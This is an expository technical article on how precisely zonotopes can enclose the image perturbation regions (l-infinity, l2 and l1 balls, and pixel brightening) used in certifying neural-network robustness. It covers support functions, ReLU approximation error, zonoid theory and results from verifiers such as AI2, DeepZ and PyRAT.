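# How precisely zonotopes can enclose the image perturbations used in robustness certification

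## Perturbation regions, zonotopes and what counts as a precise enclosure

An image classifier is locally robust at an image if it assigns the same label to that image and to every version of it that a stated kind and size of change can produce. Accurate classifiers often lack this property, and a change too small for a person to notice can change the label. Researchers call an image altered in this way an adversarial example. Testing altered images one at a time can reveal such a failure but can hardly rule one out. In *AI2* (2018), Gehr, Mirman and colleagues calculated that brightening the 84 lightest pixels of a single handwritten 8 can produce more than 10^1154 different images. Certification replaces these tests with one proof that covers the whole set.

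The usual proof has three steps. It starts from the perturbation region, the set of all inputs that the given kind and size of change can produce from one original input. This set often has an awkward shape, so the verifier (the program that looks for the proof) first puts it inside a simpler set, called an enclosure or over-approximation, that a computer can store as one or two matrices. The verifier then passes the enclosure through the network layer by layer, computing at each layer a set that contains every possible output. Finally, it checks whether the correct label has the highest score at every point of the last set. If so, the correct label has the highest score for every perturbed image. Gehr and colleagues built AI2, the first analyser to carry out this kind of proof for convolutional networks.

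A loose enclosure never yields a false proof, but it can prevent a true one because it contains spurious inputs, which are points the perturbation cannot produce. Suppose a classifier recognises a 7 at every angle between −10 and 10 degrees, but the enclosure also contains the average of two of those rotated images, which no rotation produces. If the classifier labels this average a 2, then the claim that it labels every point of the enclosure a 7 is false. No verifier can prove that claim, however carefully it treats the layers, even though the classifier is robust to the rotations. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, note that verification often ends without a verdict because enclosures are too conservative. The standard remedy is to split the problem into subproblems, of which there can be exponentially many.

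### The zonotope and its support function

An image with n pixels can be written as a vector of n numbers. A zonotope is the set of points c + G e, where c is a fixed vector (the centre), G is a fixed matrix, and each entry of e ranges independently over [−1, 1]. Each column of G is a generator, a direction in which the zonotope extends from its centre. Koller and colleagues call a zonotope the "shadow" of a cube, because e fills a cube with one dimension per generator and G projects that cube into the space of images. A line segment is a zonotope with one generator. A box, which allows each pixel its own interval of values, is a zonotope whose generators are parallel to the pixel axes.

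Most of what follows rests on one formula. Take a linear score w·x, where w holds one weight per pixel, and ask how large the score can get on the zonotope. At the point c + G e the score is

w·c + e₁(w·g₁) + e₂(w·g₂) + … + e_q(w·g_q).

The entries of e do not constrain each other, so each term can reach its own maximum: set eᵢ to +1 where w·gᵢ is positive and to −1 where it is negative. The largest value is therefore

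h(w) = w·c + Σ |w·gᵢ|.

This is the support function of the zonotope, the largest value of the linear score as a function of w. With a minus sign in front of the sum, the formula gives the smallest value, which *From Points to Sets* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses to find the worst case of a safety condition over all states that a drone might be in. Verifiers need this smallest value at the end of every robustness proof. For each rival class, they choose w so that w·y is the correct class's score minus the rival's, and the proof succeeds if the smallest value of w·y over the output zonotope is positive for every rival. When w selects a single pixel, the formula gives that pixel's range, which is its central value plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of the entries in its row of G.

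A zonotope is convex and centrally symmetric. It is convex because the cube is convex and a linear map followed by a shift preserves convexity, so if two images belong to it, so does every blend of the two. It is symmetric because replacing e by −e turns c + G e into c − G e, so every point has a mirror image on the other side of the centre. If a perturbation region lacks either property, any single zonotope that encloses it also contains inputs outside the region. Linear constraints on e remove the symmetry, and with enough of them the resulting "constrained zonotope" can be any bounded convex polyhedron. Its bounds can then no longer be computed as a sum of absolute values, so *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) solves linear programs instead.

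### What the layers add

A network alternates affine maps, x ↦ Wx + b, with simple nonlinear functions. The affine maps lose no precision, because each sends the zonotope c + G e to another zonotope, (Wc + b) + (WG)e, which contains exactly the images of the original points.

The most common nonlinear function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, and zonotopes cannot represent the bend at zero exactly. If a neuron's input x ranges over [l, u], the neuron passes x on unchanged when l ≥ 0 and outputs zero when u ≤ 0, and both cases are exact. If the range straddles zero, the verifier encloses the graph of the function in a slanted band. In the version that Debbas and colleagues write out, the output becomes λx + μ + μe′, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)), where e′ is a new variable in [−1, 1]. This variable adds a generator to the zonotope that represents only approximation error.

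*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example network small enough to check by hand. Two inputs range over [0, 1], two hidden neurons compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the output adds them. The true output range is [0, 2]. The sum x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so only the difference, which ranges over [−1, 1], needs a band. With λ = 1/2 and μ = 1/4, the computed output range is [0, 2.5]. (The paper makes its error term twice as wide as the formula requires, which is still sound, and gets [0, 3].) The input region is a box, which the zonotope matches exactly, so all of the excess comes from approximating one ReLU.

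In deep networks this error can far outweigh everything else. In an extreme case, *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) feeds a network's output zonotope back in as its next input, reducing the number of generators each time. Every enclosure stayed finite with three layers, but with eight the median size passed 10^6 after eleven rounds.

Input precision and layer precision are thus separate, but they interact. A spurious input can extend a neuron's range across zero, which adds an error term that the true region would not have needed. If the range already crosses zero, doubling it doubles μ.

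Zonotopes are still in use, partly because their arithmetic consists of matrix operations that suit graphics processors. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) rank thirteen verifiers in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, propagates linear bounds instead of zonotopes, but vibecheck in second place uses zonotopes among other techniques, PyRAT in third relies on several kinds of them, and CORA in sixth is built on them. Other work from 2026 applies zonotopes beyond image robustness. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) bound how far the simplified networks that researchers use to interpret language models differ from the originals. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) train networks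 that prove a physical system never enters an unsafe state. *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2026) uses a related type of set that can have curved boundaries.

### Four points and three shapes

Gehr and colleagues illustrate the choice of shape with a region of four points in the plane: (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The smallest box around them is 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2, 1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 3, which contains nine points with integer coordinates. Their zonotope has centre (1, 2) and generators (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). It is a hexagon, formed by cutting two opposite corners off the box, and contains seven integer points. Their polyhedron contains five. It is the convex hull of the four points, so no convex shape that encloses them can be smaller.

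All three shapes contain (1, 2) because they are convex and it lies halfway between (1, 1) and (1, 3). Any enclosing zonotope centred at (1, 2) must also contain (0, 2) and (2, 3), because it is symmetric about its centre and these points are the mirror images of (2, 2) and (0, 1). The box adds (2, 1) and (0, 3) only because it bounds the two coordinates independently.

Whether the extra points matter depends on the property to be proved. Gehr and colleagues apply a linear map whose first output is y₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ and try to prove that y₁ ≥ −2. The property holds on the four points, where y₁ is never below −1. The proof fails with the box, because its corner (0, 3) gives y₁ = −3. For the zonotope, the weights w = (2, −1) give w·c = 0, and the three generators can lower y₁ by 0.5, 1 and 0.5, so the minimum is exactly −2 and the proof succeeds. The zonotope would be too loose to prove y₁ ≥ −1.5,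 although that also holds on the four points.

### Measuring the fit

Counting integer points works only for regions drawn on squared paper. Four other measures are useful, and the choice among them depends on the region.

The strictest standard is equality, where the enclosure contains the region and nothing more. Two closed convex sets are equal exactly when their support functions agree for every w, so for convex regions we can check equality algebraically using the formula above. A region that is not convex cannot equal a single zonotope.

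Where equality fails, the excess of the support function in a direction w is the enclosure's largest value of w·x minus the region's. For a linear classifier, if w is the weight vector of a rival class minus that of the correct class, the excess is exactly how far the margin that the verifier can certify falls short of the true worst-case margin. A region and its convex hull have the same support function, so the excess doesn't detect points that are in the hull but not in the region, like (1, 2) above. Including these points doesn't change the worst-case margin of a linear classifier, but it may change that of a deep network.

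The scaling factor summarises all directions in one number, which is how much the region must be enlarged about a common centre to cover the enclosure. *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes* (2024) defines it as the smallest r for which r times one set contains the other. If the region is convex and the centre is at the origin, r is the largest ratio, over all directions w, of the enclosure's support function to the region's. A factor of 1 means the two sets are equal. Computing r can be hard. *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues, 2026) studies a zonotope inside a convex body that an algorithm can examine only by testing whether single points belong to the body. It proves that the best approximation factor a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee grows like √(d/log d) with the dimension d.

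The measures for the four points are given below, using 2x₁ − x₂ as the score and (1, 2) as the centre. The scaling factors refer to the convex hull.

| Enclosure | Integer points | Minimum of 2x₁ − x₂ | Excess | Scaling factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyhedron | 5 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Zonotope | 7 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| Box | 9 | −3 | 2 | 3 |

The last measure suits changes that depend on a few parameters, such as an angle of rotation. For these, a verifier can compute a lower and an upper bound on each pixel's value that are linear in the parameters. The gap between the two bounds at a given parameter value is how much the pixel can still vary within the enclosure once the parameters are fixed. If both bounds have the same slope, the enclosure is a zonotope with one generator per parameter, which moves all the pixels together, and one further generator per pixel, half as long as the gap. The bounds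 should be allowed to slope, because constant bounds give a box, which loses every relation between pixels. In the example above, the box and the zonotope have the same range in each coordinate, but the proof works only with the zonotope. MetaRoom, a benchmark in the competition that Ladner and colleagues report, nevertheless uses constant bounds. Its images are those a camera sees during a tiny movement along or about a single axis, so they depend on one parameter, but the verifiers receive a box in 5,376 dimensions.

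Volume is nearly useless as a measure of precision here. The greyscale digits of MNIST, a standard test set, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Rotating one of them through a range of angles traces out a curve in 784-dimensional space, and a curve has volume zero. So does every zonotope with fewer than 784 generators, including one that is a thousand times too long. Thickening that zonotope very slightly in all directions makes its volume positive, and so infinitely larger than the region's, although the change would affect hardly any classifier. The scaling factor has a related weakness, because it is infinite as soon as the enclosure leaves the flat subspace that the curve spans. Volume is misleading even for regions where it is positive, since enlarging a set by 1 per cent in each of 784 dimensions multiplies its volume by about 2,400. Ladner and Althoff report that a training method shrank a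 certified error bound in 768 dimensions by roughly 90 per cent, and they also report the same improvement as a relative volume of about 10^−779 for the error set.

### The claim in AI2

Gehr and colleagues wrote that their method applies whenever zonotopes can cover the perturbed inputs precisely, meaning "without adding too many inputs that do not capture actual perturbations". They wrote that a single zonotope exactly captures the region of an l-infinity attack, which may change every pixel by up to a fixed amount, and their brightening region, in which each sufficiently light pixel may independently become lighter. They argued that rotations and translations have few parameters and therefore "can be overapproximated by a set of zonotopes in a precise way".

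The statement about rotations and translations is weaker than it may look, because Gehr and colleagues don't specify how many zonotopes the set contains, define "too many inputs" or measure either one. Their experiments certify brightening regions and line segments, each of which is a single zonotope. AI2 can handle sets of up to 128 zonotopes, but it uses them to separate cases that arise inside the network. When they wrote the paper, they were still building a library to model rotations.

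The claim has a sound idea behind it, which is to split the range of the parameters into pieces and enclose each piece separately. Kranzlmüller and colleagues cover a bent, non-convex set this way, with a union of zonotopes that becomes tighter with each round of splitting. If the pixel values depend continuously on the parameters, small enough pieces bring the spurious inputs arbitrarily close to real ones. However, the number of zonotopes grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With 20 pieces per parameter, a rotation needs 20 zonotopes and a translation in two directions needs 400, but a perturbation with a separate parameter for each of 784 pixels would need 20^784.

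In the l-infinity region, every pixel has its own parameter, yet one zonotope is enough without any splitting. Having few parameters makes splitting practical, but how much splitting a region needs depends on its shape, especially on how far the images deviate from a straight line as a parameter changes.

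## Norm balls: l-infinity, l2 and l1

A norm ball contains every image that differs from an original image a by at most ε, as measured by the norm. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel, the l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), an l1 perturbation with ε = 1 can turn one black pixel white or lighten a hundred pixels by 0.01 each. All three balls have as many parameters as the image has pixels, which is far too many to split, so a single enclosure has to cover the whole ball.

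The support function of each ball follows from how an attacker would use the budget to raise a linear score w·x as far as possible above its value at a. Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₂ is the length of w, and ‖w‖∞ is the largest absolute weight.

| Norm of the change | Best way to raise the score | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | change every pixel by ε, in the direction of its weight's sign | ε‖w‖₁ |
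| l2 | change the pixels in proportion to their weights | ε‖w‖₂ |
| l1 | spend the whole budget on a pixel with the largest absolute weight | ε‖w‖∞ |

The norm in the last column is the dual of the norm that limits the change. In general, an lp ball of radius ε allows a rise of up to ε times the lq norm of w, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

### The l-infinity ball is a box

In the l-infinity ball, each pixel ranges over [aᵢ − ε, aᵢ + ε] independently, so the ball is a box. As a zonotope, it has centre a and one generator of length ε along each pixel's axis. Its support function is w·a + Σ |εwᵢ| = w·a + ε‖w‖₁, which agrees with the table for every w. AI2's statement that one zonotope captures this region exactly is therefore correct.

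Valid brightnesses lie between 0 and 1, so a verifier can cut the ball down to that range. The result is still a box, because the limits apply to each pixel separately. Pixel i then ranges from lᵢ = max(0, aᵢ − ε) to uᵢ = min(1, aᵢ + ε). *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) gives the conversion to a zonotope, in which pixel i has centre (uᵢ + lᵢ)/2 and a generator of length (uᵢ − lᵢ)/2. With ε = 0.1, a grey pixel of value 0.5 keeps its full range, but a black pixel ranges only over [0, 0.1], with centre 0.05 and a generator of length 0.05. Most pixels of an MNIST digit are black, so a verifier that omits this step makes most of the generators twice as long as necessary.

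Zonotopes enclose l-infinity balls exactly, so any error in experiments on these balls comes from the layers. The standard early results come from *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), in which Singh, Gehr and colleagues presented the verifier DeepZ, a successor to AI2. On a small fully connected network, AI2 proved robustness for significantly fewer images than DeepZ and took longer, even though both verifiers can start from the same zonotope. AI2 used a generic, slow approximation of ReLU, whereas DeepZ introduced the slanted band described in the previous section. The band's slope, λ = u/(u − l), minimizes its area. For smaller slopes the area is (1 − λ)u(u − l), which falls as λ grows, and for larger slopes it is −λl(u − l), which rises.

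Singh and colleagues then certified much larger networks on the first 100 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They had trained these networks with DiffAI, a method that makes networks easier to certify.

| Test set | Hidden units | ε | Certified rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 s |
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 s |
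| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 s |
| MNIST | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | 29 s |
| MNIST | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 s |

The certified rate falls as ε grows, either because the network really does fail somewhere in the ball or because the ReLU bands are too wide. We can't separate these two causes from the rates alone, but the initial zonotope doesn't contribute to the fall, since it contains no inputs outside the ball. The time also grows, because more neurons have ranges that cross zero and each of them adds a generator. The ball and the zonotope are equal only in exact arithmetic. DeepZ allows for rounding by storing each coefficient as a tiny interval, which makes the enclosure very slightly larger than the ball.

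Verifiers in 2026 still start from a box, and the progress since DeepZ has come from how they handle the network's layers. Lemesle and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 verification competition, also won every year from 2021 to 2024. Their own verifier, PyRAT, takes the input region as one interval per input. If its first proof attempt fails, it splits the problem, either by cutting the input box into smaller boxes or by treating the positive and negative cases of a ReLU separately. The smaller boxes cover the original exactly, so splitting the input adds no spurious inputs, but in practice a verifier can split only a few of several hundred pixels.

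Transformers, the architecture of language models, are harder to certify because they multiply uncertain quantities by each other. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, tightened the bounds on these products. They tested small transformers that judge whether a sentence is positive or negative, and perturbed the embedding of one word (the vector that represents it). The average certified l-infinity radius rose from 0.0103 to 0.0112 for a three-layer model trained on Yelp reviews, and from 0.0204 to 0.0210 for a similar model trained on another dataset. A proof attempt took up to 100 seconds with the new bounds, compared with at most 21 with the older ones. They tested no more than three attention layers, citing the limits of current verification techniques and of their hardware. A zonotope can represent the l-infinity ball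 exactly here too, but the layers still restrict certification to small models.

### The l2 ball needs more generators than pixels

An l2 ball has no corners or flat faces, so it cannot equal a zonotope with finitely many generators, except when there is only one pixel. Lemesle and colleagues note that no general algorithm turns an arbitrary set into a zonotope, and that the fallback is to enclose the set in a box first. The smallest box around an l2 ball of radius ε is the l-infinity ball of the same radius, which lets each pixel change by up to ε. Over this box, a linear function with weights w can rise by as much as ε‖w‖₁, compared with ε‖w‖₂ over the l2 ball.

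The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ lies between 1 and √n. It is 1 if only one pixel has nonzero weight and √n if all the weights have the same magnitude. The scaling factor of the box is therefore √n, which is 28 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit and about 55 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. The overstatement is also large in typical directions. For weights drawn independently from a normal distribution, the ratio is close to √(2n/π), or about 22 on MNIST.

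Tilting or skewing the box does not help. If a skewed box spanned by n generators g₁, …, g_n contains the ball and shares its centre, each pair of opposite faces must be at least 2ε apart. Each generator reaches from the centre to a face, so its length is at least ε. Relative to the centre, the corners are the points ±g₁ ± g₂ … ± g_n. When their squared distances from the centre are averaged, the cross terms cancel, leaving the sum of the generators' squared lengths, which is at least nε². At least one corner is therefore at least ε√n from the centre, and the scaling factor is again at least √n.

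Using more generators than pixels makes the enclosure tighter. For a two-pixel image, two generators of equal length at right angles make a square, and a square around a circle has a scaling factor of √2, or 1.41. Four generators of equal length, spaced at 45 degrees, make a regular octagon with a factor of 1.08. Eight make a 16-sided polygon with a factor of 1.02. The polygons approach the circle as the number of generators grows.

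The same construction works in every dimension. The segment from −v to v has support function |w·v|, and adding segments adds their support functions. If many short segments are spread evenly over all directions, the sum of |w·v| barely depends on the direction of w, so it is nearly proportional to ‖w‖₂. *Approximation of zonoids by zonotopes* (Bourgain, Lindenstrauss and Milman, 1989) uses the term zonoid for any set that zonotopes can approximate arbitrarily closely in Hausdorff distance. Every zonotope is a zonoid, and so is the l2 ball.

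Covering the directions of n-dimensional space evenly takes a number of segments that grows exponentially with n, but Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman proved in 1977 that a number proportional to n is enough for a given precision. In 1985 Gordon improved their bound, showing that a zonotope around the l2 ball can reach a scaling factor of 1 + δ with at most Cn/δ² segments, where C is a constant. Bourgain and colleagues extended the result to all zonoids, with an extra factor of (log n)³ and a slightly worse dependence on δ. They also showed that, for large fixed n, the number of segments needed for the l2 ball must grow almost as fast as 1/δ².

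Reis and Rothvoss (2026), in *Linear-size ℓ₁ sparsifiers*, removed the logarithms by proving that every zonotope in n dimensions, however many generators it has, lies within a factor of 1 ± δ of one with O(n/δ²) generators. This settled a question Schechtman asked in 1986. In 2022, the best bound for general zonotopes still had a factor of log n (Heck, Reis and Rothvoss, *The Vector Balancing Constant for Zonotopes*). The 2026 proof does not give a fast algorithm. Its reduced zonotope consists of rescaled generators of the original one, and the stated time to find it is exponential in their number.

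Gordon's inequality for random matrices makes the constant for the l2 ball explicit. It implies that some zonotope with N generators has a scaling factor of at most (1 + t)/(1 − t), where t = √(πn/2N), if t < 1. On MNIST, about 11,100 generators are enough for a factor of 2, and about 543,000 for a factor of 1.1. The second zonotope has a matrix of more than 400 million entries, which the verifier would have to pass through every layer, whereas the box needs only 784 numbers besides its centre. The verifier must also be certain that its zonotope contains the whole ball, and checking this for a particular set of random generators means minimising Σ |w·gᵢ| over all w of length 1, which is not a convex problem. Zonotopes can therefore enclose the l2 ball as precisely as desired, but they represent it poorly, because the ball's own support function is a single norm.

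### Which norm balls are zonoids

For images with two pixels, every norm ball is a zonoid, because zonotopes can approximate any centrally symmetric convex shape in the plane as closely as desired. The l1 ball is itself a zonotope in this case, since it is a square standing on one corner. Bourgain and colleagues state that with three or more pixels, the lp ball is a zonoid exactly when p is at least 2. The l2 and l-infinity balls are therefore zonoids, but the l1 ball is not.

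The reason is easiest to see from the support function. A set centred at the origin is a zonoid if and only if its support function at w is the average of |w·v| over some distribution of vectors v, up to a constant factor (Ryabogin and Zvavitch, 2026, *Zonoids whose polars are zonoids*). Each w defines a function that sends v to w·v, and the average of |w·v| is the size of that function in the space L1, where size means average absolute value. A norm ball is therefore a zonoid exactly when its dual norm embeds in L1, meaning that every w can be represented by a function in L1 whose size equals the dual norm of w. Bolker described this connection in 1969.

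The dual of the lp norm is the lq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so p ≥ 2 corresponds to q between 1 and 2. A suitable random vector v exists for each such q. For q = 1, v can be a unit vector along a randomly chosen axis, which makes the average of |w·v| equal to ‖w‖₁/n. For q = 2, v can have independent normal entries, which makes w·v normal with a standard deviation proportional to ‖w‖₂. For values of q in between, the entries can be drawn independently from a q-stable distribution, so that w·v is distributed like a single entry multiplied by the lq norm of w.

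When q is greater than 2 and there are at least three pixels, no such vector exists. Most of this range follows from Hlawka's inequality for three real numbers,

|a| + |b| + |c| + |a + b + c| ≥ |a + b| + |b + c| + |a + c|.

A support function that is an average of |w·v| must satisfy the same inequality for any three weight vectors, because the inequality holds for each v. Take (−1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, −1), and measure them with the l-infinity norm, which is the dual norm for the l1 ball. Each vector has norm 1, and so does their sum (1, 1, 1), so the left side is 4. The three pairwise sums are (0, 0, 2), (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), each with norm 2, so the right side is 6. The inequality fails, so the l1 ball is not a zonoid. The same three vectors show that the lp ball is not a zonoid for any p below log₂ 3 (about 1.58). Dor proved in 1976 that the lq norm does not embed in L1 for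 any q above 2, which covers the remaining values of p below 2.

The shape of its faces also proves that the l1 ball of a three-pixel image is not a zonoid. Bourgain and colleagues note that every face of a zonotope has a centre of symmetry. This l1 ball is an octahedron, whose triangular faces have no centre of symmetry, so it is not a zonotope. It is not a zonoid either, because any polyhedron that is a zonoid is also a zonotope.

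### No zonotope fits the l1 ball closely

These arguments show that zonotopes cannot come arbitrarily close to the l1 ball, but not how large the gap is. The gap grows with the square root of the number of pixels, and this can be proved using only averages.

Suppose a zonotope with generators g₁, …, g_q contains the l1 ball of radius ε around a. We can assume the zonotope is also centred at a, because moving its centre can only increase the larger of its reaches from a in the directions w and −w. Its reach in both directions is then H(w) = Σ |w·gᵢ|.

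Look first along the axes. The ball contains the image in which pixel j alone is lighter by ε, so H must be at least ε for the weight vector that selects pixel j. For that vector, H is the sum of the absolute values of the generators' entries at pixel j. Adding up these sums over all n pixels gives

Σ ‖gᵢ‖₁ ≥ nε.

For any vector with n entries, the l1 norm is at most √n times the l2 norm, so Σ ‖gᵢ‖₂ ≥ ε√n.

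Now let s be a vector of n random signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Khintchine's inequality states that, for any fixed vector g, the average of |s·g| is at least ‖g‖₂/√2. Applying it to every generator and adding the results shows that the average of H(s) is at least

Σ ‖gᵢ‖₂/√2 ≥ ε√(n/2).

In the direction of some sign vector s, the zonotope must reach at least its average over all sign vectors. The ball reaches only ε‖s‖∞ = ε in that direction, because the largest absolute entry of s is 1. The zonotope therefore extends at least √(n/2) times as far as the ball in that direction, however many generators it has. For 784 pixels, this lower bound is 19.8.

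The l2 ball shows that this is nearly the best possible bound. It contains the l1 ball of the same radius, since the length of a change is never more than the sum of its absolute entries. Its reach is ε‖w‖₂, which is at most √n times the l1 ball's reach, ε‖w‖∞. Zonotopes can enclose the l2 ball as tightly as desired, so they can enclose the l1 ball with a scaling factor arbitrarily close to √n, where √n is 28 on MNIST. The surrounding box has a scaling factor of n, or 784 on MNIST, because its reach, ε‖w‖₁, can be n times ε‖w‖∞.

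The exact optimum lies between 19.8 and 28. The lower bound can be improved because no generator makes both inequalities in the proof above tight. Khintchine's inequality is tight for a vector with two equal entries and zeros elsewhere, whereas ‖g‖₁ equals √n‖g‖₂ only if all n entries have the same magnitude. Bounding the average of |s·g| directly in terms of ‖g‖₁ combines the two steps and gives a better bound. This average is a convex function of g and does not change when the entries of g are reordered or change sign, so among vectors with the same l1 norm it is smallest when all entries have the same magnitude. The scaling factor is therefore at least Mₙ, the average absolute value of a sum of n random signs, which is about √(2n/π), or 22.3 for 784 pixels.

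One zonotope attains this value. For each pair of opposite sign vectors ±s, it has one generator, (ε/2^(n−1))s. Its reach in a direction w is therefore ε times the average of |s·w|. For three pixels, the generators are (ε/4)(1, ±1, ±1), and they span a rhombic dodecahedron, a solid with twelve diamond-shaped faces. In the direction (1, 1, 1), it reaches (ε/4)(3 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 1.5ε and the octahedron reaches ε, so the ratio is 1.5, which equals M₃. For 784 pixels, the construction has 2^783 generators. By a theorem of Reis and Rothvoss, a number of generators proportional to n would do almost as well, but the best achievable factor is still 22.3.

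These factors describe the worst direction. For normally distributed weights, the largest of 784 absolute values is typically about 3.4 standard deviations. The best zonotope allows a rise of about 22 standard deviations times ε, so it overstates the effect of the attack by a factor of between six and seven, and the box does so by a factor of more than 180. The overstatement would be much smaller for a linear classifier that relies mainly on one pixel.

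### Calculating with the norm itself

A verifier doesn't need to enclose an l2 or l1 ball in a zonotope, because the first layer of a network computes linear functions of the input, and the dual norm gives their exact ranges. Suppose ε = 1 and a neuron has 784 weights, all equal to 0.05, and a value before ReLU of 2 at the original image. Over the l2 ball, this value changes by at most ‖w‖₂ = 1.4, so it ranges over [0.6, 3.4] and ReLU leaves it unchanged. Over the surrounding box, it could change by ‖w‖₁ = 39.2 and range over [−37.2, 41.2]. The zonotope approximation of ReLU would then need a band with a half-height μ of about 9.8, although no image in the l2 ball brings the value below 0.6. Over the l1 ball, the value changes by at most 0.05.

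If the verifier kept only these ranges, it would enclose the first layer's outputs in a box and lose the relations between neurons. Huang and colleagues avoid this by working backwards from a later neuron to the input, bounding the neuron from below and above by linear functions of the input. They then use the dual norm to find the minimum of the lower bound and the maximum of the upper bound over the lp ball. For a lower bound W·x + b, the minimum is W·a + b − ε‖W‖_q. This last step is exact for every norm, so all of the error comes from the linear bounds on the layers in between.

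The multi-norm zonotope, which Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, introduced, carries the norm forwards instead. It has two groups of variables. Its points are c + Af + Ge, where the entries of e range independently over [−1, 1] as usual, but the vector f must satisfy ‖f‖_p ≤ 1. The support function is

w·c + ‖Aᵀw‖_q + ‖Gᵀw‖₁.

An l2 or l1 ball is exactly such a set, with c = a, A equal to ε times the identity matrix, and no generators in G. Affine layers transform c, A and G without error, and each ReLU band adds a generator to G, as with an ordinary zonotope. This takes only a little more computation than an ordinary zonotope, because the verifier can still evaluate the support function directly from a formula.

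Bonaert and colleagues used this method to certify transformers for average radii 28 times as large as the previous state of the art. That 28 equals √784 is a coincidence, since their inputs were sentences. Huang and colleagues, however, find that multi-norm zonotopes are notably more efficient than full backward propagation but do not give better verification results. The factor of 28 presumably comes from a comparison with a faster, looser method.

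The results of Huang and colleagues also suggest how much a box would reduce the certified radius in practice. Their better method certified a one-layer Yelp model for average radii of 1.275 in the l1 norm, 0.323 in the l2 norm and 0.0275 in the l-infinity norm. A verifier that enclosed the l1 or l2 ball in a box would have to certify the l-infinity ball of the same radius, so it could certify an average radius of at most about 0.0275 in all three norms. Across the six models they tested, treating the norm exactly made the average certified l2 radius 12 to 14 times the l-infinity radius, and the l1 radius 46 to 85 times.

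A constrained zonotope, which adds linear constraints on the variables e, can also describe the l1 ball exactly. Each pixel gets two variables, pᵢ for lightening and mᵢ for darkening, both between 0 and 1. The pixel's value is xᵢ = aᵢ + ε(pᵢ − mᵢ), and all the pᵢ and mᵢ together must add up to at most 1. With the variables rescaled to [−1, 1], this is a constrained zonotope with 2n generators (1,568 on MNIST) and one linear inequality.

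Instead of passing each bound to a general solver, Lemesle and colleagues give each constraint a multiplier λ ≥ 0, which penalises points that violate the constraint, and search for the best λ. For the l1 ball, their method gives the lower bound

w·a − λ − Σ max(0, ε|wᵢ| − λ).

With λ = 0, this is w·a − ε‖w‖₁, the bound from the surrounding box. With λ = ε‖w‖∞, every term of the sum vanishes and the bound is w·a − ε‖w‖∞, the exact minimum over the l1 ball. Every value of λ in between also gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop searching early without risking a false proof. PyRAT uses the constraints mainly to tighten the ReLU bands. It adds two constraints for every neuron whose range crosses zero, so a deep network needs many multipliers.

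Constrained zonotopes can also represent the limits on brightness. If some pixels are close to black or white, cutting the l1 ball to the valid range destroys its symmetry, so a multi-norm zonotope can no longer represent it exactly. A constrained zonotope still can if the ranges of its variables are shortened so that pᵢ is at most (1 − aᵢ)/ε and mᵢ at most aᵢ/ε. It can only approximate the l2 ball, because finitely many linear constraints produce flat faces. The dual-norm formula remains a valid bound for the clipped l2 ball, but it is no longer exact. For example, pixels in an entirely black image can only become lighter. If ε is at most 1 and at least one weight is positive, the largest rise in the score is ε times the length of the vector of positive weights, but the formula also includes the negative weights.

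## Brightening each pixel independently

Gehr and colleagues ran most of their experiments on a region that models changes in lighting. Given a number δ between 0 and 1, each pixel whose original value is at least 1 − δ may take any value from the original up to 1 (white), independently of the other pixels. Darker pixels stay fixed.

Their worked example is a three-pixel image, x = (0.6, 0.85, 0.9), with δ = 0.2. The threshold is 0.8, so the first pixel stays at 0.6 while the second ranges over [0.85, 1] and the third over [0.9, 1]. The region is a flat rectangle in three-dimensional space. As a zonotope, it has

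c = (0.6, 0.925, 0.95), g₁ = (0, 0.075, 0), g₂ = (0, 0, 0.05).

Setting e₁ = e₂ = −1 gives the original image, and e₁ = e₂ = 1 gives the brightest one, (0.6, 1, 1). The choices of e₁ and e₂ give every image in the region and no others, so the zonotope equals the region.

The same construction works for any image. Each light pixel gets a centre of (1 + xᵢ)/2 and a generator of length (1 − xᵢ)/2, and the fixed pixels need no generators. The largest value of a linear score is then

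w·x + Σ max(0, wᵢ)(1 − xᵢ),

where the sum runs over the light pixels. An attacker reaches this value by turning every light pixel with a positive weight white and leaving the rest alone. The AI2 paper is therefore right that a single zonotope captures this region exactly, for the same reason as with the l-infinity ball: both regions are boxes.

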